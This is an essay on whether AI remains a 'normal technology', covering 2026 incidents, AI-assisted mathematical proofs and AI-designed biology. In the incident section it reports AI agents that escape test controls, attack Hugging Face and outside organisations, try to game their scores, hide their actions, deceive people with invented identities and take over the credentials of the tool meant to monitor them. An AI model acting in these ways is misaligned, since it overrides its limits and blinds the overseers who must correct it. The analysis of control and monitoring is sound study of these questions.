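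Narayanan and Kapoor think this history supports their view, since better tools and training account for much of the improvement. But they also claim that trained teams are now near the limit, and the fact that earlier supposed limits were broken is a reason to doubt that claim, even if better tools and training were the cause. A commenter on Alexander's post drew the opposite lesson from athletics, where runners keep setting records by smaller and smaller margins, as one would expect near a limit. Forecasting has too short a history to show which pattern it follows.

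They also left Alexander's defence of the word "superintelligence" unanswered. He cites a half-serious 2017 paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. One such argument is that size has several dimensions, so a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner. Yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a human, just as Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew. This refutes the idea that "far more intelligent than people" has no meaning. It does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that power matters more than intelligence, in the way that a pilot decides where a jumbo jet goes even though the jet is far larger.

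Alexander doubts that people could stay in control of very capable AI systems, and he compares computer security with espionage to explain why. The staff who protect a company's email can assume that their spam filter is not plotting against them, but an intelligence agency cannot assume the same of its officers. It therefore works hard to check their loyalty, even if its other security is good. Alexander thinks controlling a very capable AI system would be more like the agency's problem, so he does not expect control without alignment to last. In 2025, the disagreement was about hypothetical systems.

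### The incidents of 2026

*Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, over a weekend in July 2026. The model was taking a test of its hacking ability, but the attack looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group.

OpenAI published its account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI said several of its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of its own research systems, as well as those of Hugging Face. One internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and it described their actions as "misaligned" with the goals of their assigned tasks.

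METR investigated with another research group, Redwood Research, and reported on the same day. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work separately, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the test was scoring them. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some tasks were effectively impossible as set. The agents divided up the work, and some tried to interfere with their scores or conceal what they had done.

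The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* describes some of the consequences. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks. OpenAI took about two months to get a full picture of what its agents had been doing, and it needed Hugging Face's disclosure to get there. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI without access to the model, so they could not test its behaviour.

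Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. According to the Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports Anthropic's explanation that the instructions stated there was no internet access and set no limits on what the model could touch, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise. The institute is more critical and sees the same pattern as at OpenAI, where a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

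On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a report on agents that had acted without permission in its tests. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that these agents had invented human identities and used them to deceive people. Moody also describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, partly under a name made to look like an administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a system for reporting them.

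### Negligence or something new

Moody thinks the word "rogue" makes good headlines and obscures the important issues. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) also rejects the word, but not the idea that the agents are a risk. They argue that people built the tests, set impossible tasks, reduced the safeguards and failed to watch what happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the same events as the rise and fall of three "AI civilisations", including acts of self-sacrifice. In an article published in English by her university, VUB in Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms complains that his account attracted enormous attention and that OpenAI had encouraged it by reporting the events as if the models were the main actors.

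Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the incident with a term the sociologist Charles Perrow used in the 1980s for disasters in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly, such as nuclear power stations. Small faults in such systems will sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw, however careful the operators are. The term is less comforting than it sounds, because Perrow called these accidents normal to mean that he thought them inevitable, and he concluded that people should give up nuclear power.

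ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that the head of Hugging Face called the July attack the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, and that OpenAI called it "unprecedented". Both companies were involved in the attack, so neither is a neutral judge. A company with a security failure to explain may prefer people to think that nobody could have expected it. In The Indian Express' *'We need to slow down'* (2026), Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, makes a common distinction in this debate between "tool" AI, which people can control and should keep improving, and autonomous systems, which they cannot control. He cites the swarm of agents as evidence that such autonomous systems already exist.

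Nobody at OpenAI wrote a plan to attack Hugging Face, divided the work among 700 agents or suggested that they hide it. The agents came up with these methods themselves, and no earlier tool had done anything like it on this scale. Software had escaped its maker's control before, in 1988, when a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread much further than he said he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. But Morris had written every step that his program could take.

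The agents do not seem to have developed a new goal, though. If METR is right about the purpose of the attack, they were still pursuing a good score, which the test rewarded. That fits a badly designed incentive better than a wish for freedom or power. This is not very reassuring, since a system that will break into another company for a test result can do damage without having strange aims.

Weak barriers explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Better barriers would have left that tendency in place. The incidents also bear on Alexander's comparison with espionage. According to The New Indian Express, agents later gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, along with the credentials for the tool that should have been monitoring them. Ordinary security assumes that an intruder can't reach the monitor. That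 assumption failed here with agents that the company itself had put inside.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed

Kapoor and Narayanan gave their view on 14 September in the essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI neglected known methods that would have prevented the attack. But they think controlling AI agents is still an unsolved problem, and that applying thirty-year-old techniques is not enough. They want urgent investment in better methods, legal liability for companies whose agents cause harm, and rules to ensure that staff use the controls they already have. They would still rather put extra money into control than into alignment.

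Their tone has changed noticeably. A year earlier they wrote that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard, and now they are "cautiously optimistic" that the right investments will let it keep up.

They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at a particular task, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others. They say they also paid too little attention to the risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model.

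The last admission affects a central part of their framework, which holds that AI's benefits and harms come from deployment and that the many steps between the laboratory and the world provide safety. OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face, so there were no customers, regulators or slow process of adoption between the test and the damage. Their economic argument still holds, because a break-in does not reorganise anyone's work. But their safety argument now has to cover what happens inside AI companies, where there are far fewer outside limits.

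Kapoor and Narayanan think events have supported their "continuity hypothesis", which holds that dangerous behaviour would appear while it was still fairly harmless. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they point out that the agents were far from causing serious harm, bad at hiding what they had done, and soon notorious. This is evidence against the fear that AI systems would behave perfectly until they took over. But OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents had done even when they hid it badly, and any agents that hid their actions well would not be in the record. *AI 2027* also predicts that capabilities will grow continuously, so a series of small incidents before a large one would be consistent with its forecast too.

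Companies' next steps should separate the two views better, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept them as a test of their framework. If the outcry leads to much stronger controls, society will have corrected a powerful technology in the usual way. The early signs were mixed. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that Helen Toner was already asking for far more detail about the attack in July. OpenAI later published its account and let investigators in. More than 40 companies and other organisations joined an alliance to share defensive tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* treats the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort, but it grew out of a real grievance. Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because the government had made the developers of the best American models limit what those models could do in cybersecurity. That supports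 Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on AI can disarm defenders. Other news was worse for their view. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for some way to slow down, and the UK AI Security Institute's time to test a new model before release had reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days.

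## Open mathematical problems as a dividing line

Some people think an AI system is no longer just a tool if it can answer a question that everyone who tried had failed to answer. That is different from breaking into companies' computers, which people did long before OpenAI's agents. Mathematics is a good place to test this idea because mathematicians state their questions exactly and can usually settle whether an answer is right. In 2026, AI systems answered hundreds of questions that mathematicians had left open.

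### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is a question that specialists have stated clearly but nobody has answered. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat sheet. Three points can form three such pairs, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four points can form five. Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first "somewhat famous" problem that a language model resolved.

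The best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve some open problems for a century, while other problems are open because hardly anyone has tried them. A count of solved problems therefore means little unless we also know how hard they were and how many the system failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a test set of 68 open problems of the kind Erdős posed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly solved two of them (about 3%) within a fixed budget and five (about 7%) across all attempts.

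On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Understanding AI puts the number of results in them at 706, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) puts it at 377. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that they included solutions to 90 (18%) of the top 500 open problems, at an average of three hours of computing per question. But any ranking of open problems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI decided what to publish. Epoch's set gives a lower figure for a different model and is better evidence of how often a system fails.

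### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which can take months, and they may miss a gap. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step so that a computer program can check it. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, the 2026 results relied on Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software works correctly.

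Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines an even number as a whole number added to itself. If the two numbers are *r* + *r* and *s* + *s*, their sum can be rearranged as (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*), which is also a whole number added to itself. A human reader accepts the rearrangement at a glance, but in Lean the author has to justify it from the rules of addition. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that each step follows from basic axioms or earlier results.

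The kernel could contain a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so if one version accepts a false step, the others will probably reject it.

In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Humans found that proof and put it into Lean, but by 2026 AI systems could do much of both jobs.

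A proof can pass Lean's check without establishing the intended result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, about results that OpenAI published in August, describes how this can happen. An author can add an unproved assumption as an axiom, or use Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step, and anything that depends on that step will then pass the check. The formal statement might also differ from the problem people care about. Lean's kernel cannot detect this, so a person has to compare the statement with the original problem.

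### The Navier-Stokes result

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, for example because its speed grows without limit. The question is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found a breakdown in a version of the Navier-Stokes problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force, so this can count as a solution, although an example without a force would be stronger. OpenAI wrote the whole proof in Lean and published it, so anyone can run the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company said it would not claim the prize.

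On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed directions from their unpublished work. OpenAI denied it but credited the two with concurrent work on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. If OpenAI did follow those directions, people supplied some of the ideas that made the result look like an independent discovery. A Lean check cannot settle this because it tests the proof, not the origin of the ideas. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, but few people noticed because of what else Alpöge published that day.

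### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and 1, become rarer as numbers grow. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given number, and the Riemann hypothesis limits how far that estimate can be wrong. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is

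ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to *x* grows roughly no faster than *x* to the power θ. With θ at 1/2, the estimate for a very large *x* gets about the first half of the digits right. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that this bound on the zeros holds for some θ below 1. If the best available θ were 0.9, only about the first tenth of the digits would be certain.

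OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that "in a sense" most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later Alpöge announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

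The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed a joint statement the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes its verdict that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct." The checks covered each way a formal proof can mislead. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This also rules out unfinished steps, because Lean lists the placeholder for a missing step as an extra axiom.

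The checkers also confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to this version, so he and Claude could not have quietly changed the statement to suit their proof. To guard against bugs in Lean, the checkers ran the proof through several other programs, two of which have been formally proved to reject any invalid proof.

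Common Dreams called the claim "unverified" in an article about the reaction to it, but the joint statement had already come out. Williams correctly wrote on 22 November that the proof had passed independent verification, and the proof is very unlikely to be wrong.

Official recognition will take longer, because the Clay institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. By early December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Nobody had yet published a complete human-readable account of the proof, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human fully understood it.

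A human may also have solved the problem without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo himself says it is not fit to submit. If his proof holds up, the Riemann hypothesis was within human ability and AI's advantage was speed, since Alpöge says he and Claude needed about six weeks.

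### What the people did and what the models did

Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

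Experts agree with him about the summary. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean proof gave anyone reason to take it seriously. The column also concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the human guiding the model. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

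Most of what is known about how they divided the work comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude. He announced the proof the day after the company's shares began trading, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. His praise for Claude is not independent evidence, though it may be sincere.

In August Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had produced a new result on a related question. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, called this "significant progress". Three months later Claude and Alpöge succeeded together. The difference might show how much Alpöge's guidance mattered, but in November he used an internal version of Claude, which may have been better than the one that failed.

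The most famous result of the year is therefore weaker evidence than the October release that AI can make discoveries on its own. The October release used an average of three hours of computing per problem, which probably left little time for a person to steer each proof. But people at OpenAI still built the system and decided what to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because they do not have the model.

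OpenAI has named no human authors on its mathematical results since May. A spokesperson said one paper came from "everyone at OpenAI". But thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which states that credit and responsibility belong to people. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers pointed out that OpenAI's model had used difficult human mathematics to disprove Erdős's conjecture, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself. Mathematicians also build on other people's theorems without sharing credit for their own, so dependence on earlier work does not make a system a mere tool.

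A stricter test would require new concepts. Many good human proofs would fail it, and the quasi-Riemann proof does too. Number theorists who have studied it found hidden connections between familiar ideas, including techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology had pioneered. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had "toyed with" many of these ideas without putting them together. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis works quite differently, but nobody can yet say whether it contains a new concept.

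### What people had said beforehand

Some people who find the Riemann proof alarming say it was an agreed warning sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, wrote that it was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book, describes an AI system that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing material to do so. But Bostrom was illustrating how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. His scenario gives no reason to think that any system able to prove the hypothesis could also take over the solar system.

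The sceptics' earlier statements matter more, because without them the sceptics could dismiss any achievement afterwards. Narayanan came closest to naming this achievement in July 2026, when he said that language models were nowhere near connecting distant fields in surprising ways. Less than three months later, OpenAI published a proof that Dunn called "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

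This counts against Narayanan's claim, though he might say that the ideas in the proof were not distant enough. He may still be partly right that creativity is hard to automate because nobody can verify it, since in mathematics a computer can at least verify creative results. If he is right about the cause, machines should make original discoveries in mathematics sooner than in most other fields.

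Narayanan and Kapoor, like the *AI 2027* team, predicted that AI would still not "independently discover new science" in early 2029. That prediction also looks weaker after the October release than it did after a single proof in September. Because both teams made it, its failure would not favour either view.

The quasi-Riemann proof weakens Farrell and colleagues' view less than one might expect, because the proof looks like the kind of hidden pattern in human knowledge that they expected models to find.

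These sceptics underestimated how soon AI would make original discoveries, or at least left little room for discoveries this large, but they did not treat such discoveries as the boundary between normal and abnormal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor drew that boundary at strong AGI and gave self-improvement as an example of what might upset their framework, so it would be unfair to say they have now moved it.

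Other people also misjudged the speed of progress. A month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that humans and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Surprises like these are a reason to be less confident in any claim that AI will be unable to do something for decades, including Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

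### Whether success in mathematics carries over

A proponent of the normal technology view can accept all these results but argue that mathematics is unusual. It requires no experiments, so AI can practise proofs as quickly and harmlessly as AlphaZero practised chess. Proofs are also quick to check. Volunteers certified the Riemann proof in a day, while doctors often need more than a decade to find out whether a new treatment works.

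Lean probably helped to produce the proof as well as confirm it. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake on each line, independent of the other lines, would make about 17 mistakes in 17 million lines, and its chance of making none would be about 4 in 100 million. To write a flawless proof of that length, the system needs something that catches its mistakes as it works. Few fields have anything as reliable as Lean for this, so success at a very long proof is weak evidence that the same system could run a hospital for a year, where mistakes can go unnoticed until they have hurt someone.

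The proof will also change little outside mathematics for now. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* states that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. Most mathematicians already believed it, and many had proved theorems that assumed it. Those theorems no longer need that assumption. Alpöge's proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but theorems that assume still broader versions remain conditional.

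People who think the results matter for other fields can point out that Claude, unlike AlphaZero, is a general language model, and that people use models of the same family to write letters and computer programs. Soon after Alpöge's announcement, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI research, wrote that AI could become the greatest contributor to progress "across nearly every field". Common Dreams read this as an implicit reaction to the proof. But a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

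The skills are most likely to transfer where people can check answers quickly, most obviously in software, for which Lean was originally built. A system that can write millions of lines of formal proof might prove that a bank's payment program does exactly what its specification requires, which would make the program much harder to attack. That would help the defenders on whom Narayanan and Kapoor rely. But people would still need to examine the specification, which can omit something important, just as a formal statement can fail to match the problem its author meant to solve.

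Mathematicians have adopted AI quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of it, and Johannes Schmitt, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, says that some authors conceal theirs. This is evidence against the view that every profession will adopt AI slowly, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why adoption is slow elsewhere, because a mathematician can try an AI system without a regulator's permission or any risk to the public, and can discard a bad proof.

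Mathematicians have taken longer to understand what AI produces than to obtain it. Conrad called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. The harm is limited in mathematics because a computer can verify that the proof is correct before anyone understands why. A health minister given an equally incomprehensible plan by an AI system would have no such check, and would have to trust the system, try the plan on a small scale or wait until someone could explain it.

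## New biological designs as a dividing line

One proposed dividing line separates AI tools that help people study or adapt living things from systems able to invent working biology that nature never produced. Researchers have to make and test a new protein or virus to find out whether it works, because biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Computer calculations made beforehand are only predictions.

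AI contributes to new biological designs in at least three ways. A specialised model trained on genetic or protein data can propose a new stretch of DNA but cannot do general tasks such as drafting a letter. A general chatbot can help a scientist read, plan and analyse. Some newer systems take a project from an idea to a tested result and choose what to try along the way. The main weakness of the proposed dividing line is that it depends only on the design produced, so it treats all three alike.

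### Genomes that nature never produced

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI models had written the genomes of 16 working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* quotes Brian Hie, a computational biologist on the team, as calling this the first entire genome generated by AI.

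The models work much like the one behind a chatbot, except that they were trained on DNA, which has only four letters. King, Driscoll and colleagues' *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, explains that writing a genome is hard because even the simplest genomes are highly complex and a single mutation can stop one from working. The researchers used a natural phage as a template. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, they built nearly 300 designs to get the 16 working phages. A mixture of these phages overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to the template phage, but a comparable mixture of natural phages could not.

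If the dividing line is designing a working genome that nature never produced, AI crossed it in 2025. But little else about a genome model fits the idea of an abnormal technology. The model has no plans, and people chose the template and did all the building and testing. Scientists had also already been using specialised models to design proteins that do not exist in nature, and few people thought those models had stopped being tools.

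The phrase "not found in nature" is also too loose. A phage that differs from its template by one harmless genetic letter may be new to nature, and evolution produces such variants all the time. Anyone who uses the line has to say how different a design must be. At least one of the 16 phages would pass a fairly strict test, because King and colleagues found that it used a protein from a distant branch of evolution.

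Designing a larger organism would be much harder than designing a phage. About 5% of the phage designs worked. If a genome twice as long worked only when both halves did, and each half independently had the same chance, about one design in 350 would work. At three times the length, about one in 6,600 would. Better models would improve those odds, but the calculation shows why CAS considers building and screening designs the main barrier, since they become harder much faster than the computing does.

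### Chatbots as assistants

A general chatbot may speed up a scientist's work without designing anything. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving Claude the raw measurements of a chemical sample. Claude took 23 minutes to return an analysis that matched the laboratory's own. The laboratory finished its report four days after the first measurement, but it recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two kinds of measurement, so the sample was probably in a queue for most of that time. Faster analysis will not shorten the queue much unless the laboratory also reorganises its work.

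It would be more worrying if a chatbot could turn a novice into a competent biologist. Language models already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to fix failed experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory, randomly assigning 153 of them to work with or without the models on tasks that matter for both medicine and weapons. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

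The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests did not translate into laboratory skill for these people, but weaker evidence that AI gives novices no help. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the true success rate. The models also date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026. A novice has to do the physical work personally, whereas an organisation with money can hire people who already know how.

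### From a prompt to a tested protein

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to design small proteins that bind to given target proteins. Many medicines work by binding to a target, and finding a new binder usually takes a specialist weeks or months. Claude decided where on each target to attach, ran specialised design models that anyone can use, and chose which designs to send for testing. Two outside companies then made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, or about 27%, compared with a usual success rate of 10% to 15%. The successful designs covered 14 of the 15 targets.

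This project meets the proposed test for novelty and comes close to carrying an idea through to a tested result. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but outside companies did the testing, and Anthropic published the prompts and data so others can check them.

Anthropic says that people did little after the initial prompt, mostly approving requests and ordering the designs. However, the prompt was about 30,000 tokens long, or roughly 20,000 words, and people had chosen the targets, many of which specialists had studied for years. A protein engineer given that much advice and a well-known problem would still deserve credit for solving it, but she would not have set her own research agenda.

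The results were also uneven. Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders for a target that several expert groups had struggled with, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers the more capable model overall, failed on it. Neither model produced a confirmed binder for one large bacterial protein in 90 attempts. This unevenness supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to a single scale of intelligence. It is also a problem for proposals to regulate only the most capable models, since a model that ranks lower overall may be better at a particular dangerous task.

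### Who discovered the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside one of these genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

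Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If all 950 agents ran throughout, they used almost 20,000 hours in total, far more than an expert would have needed. They were fast because they worked in parallel, which suits a database search better than it suits most science.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the agents had "only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had worked on the system for four years and had shared its research with Claude. It also reports a denial from Anthropic. Mestre, who had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude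 account, told CNN that the two findings were "essentially the same", in an article Scripps News carried as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Mestre thinks his material may have entered Claude's training, though he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He finds it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's wording suggests. Anthropic could test the first explanation by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before he shared anything. If that model found the same pattern, the discovery did not depend on his files. Testing the second would require the full instructions and a record of who chose which lead to follow. Without such evidence, outsiders are in much the same position as they were over the origin of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof.

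The two groups may also have reached the finding independently, as often happens in science. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had described a similar but distinct system. If several groups were close to the discovery, it was probably a natural next step for the field, and Claude's contribution was to make it quickly.

Anthropic itself says that nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Claude's claimed discovery was the repeats and an extra protein around it. Outside biologists disagreed about how independent the agents had been. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN it was "a real shift" that Claude had used its own judgement about what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University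 of Texas pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Both may be right, since a capable agent can choose well among leads that experts have taught it to look for.

The enzyme system exists in nature, so finding it would not cross the proposed line, even though the agents seem to have used far more judgement than a genome model does.

| Project | New to nature? | What AI did | What people did |
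|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteriophages | Yes | Wrote the genomes | Chose the template, built and tested the designs |
| Protein binders | Yes | Planned the work, ran specialised models, selected designs | Chose the targets, wrote a long prompt, made and tested the proteins |
| Enzyme system | No | Searched the data and picked a lead | Set the direction and ran the experiments |

If the worry is about AI acting without people, the last two columns matter more than whether the product is new.

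### A line that one company already uses

Anthropic already distinguishes known from novel designs when it assesses whether its models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1, the lower threshold, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which today require very rare expertise.

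Known and novel biological weapons call for different precautions. The main fear with a known weapon is that many more people could make it, though governments may already have tests or treatments for it. There may be no defence ready against a novel weapon, so the shortage of people able to design one is a form of protection, which a model that could replace those people would remove.

Anthropic's response is to control access. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. These safeguards also limit useful work, because drug designers use the same skills and Anthropic has withheld protein design from Fable's general users.

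In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it did the same for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. These decisions do not contradict the trial in which AI gave novices no measurable help, because they are partly precautionary, and a company may reasonably guard against an ability it cannot rule out.

In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

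Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 shortly before. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records the change in connection with a document of 28 May. The earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more precise, but it also seems harder to meet. A model that made an expert team much more dangerous without replacing its leading specialist might have met the old definition but would not meet the new one. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 is such a model, though an outsider would want to know whether it would have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording.

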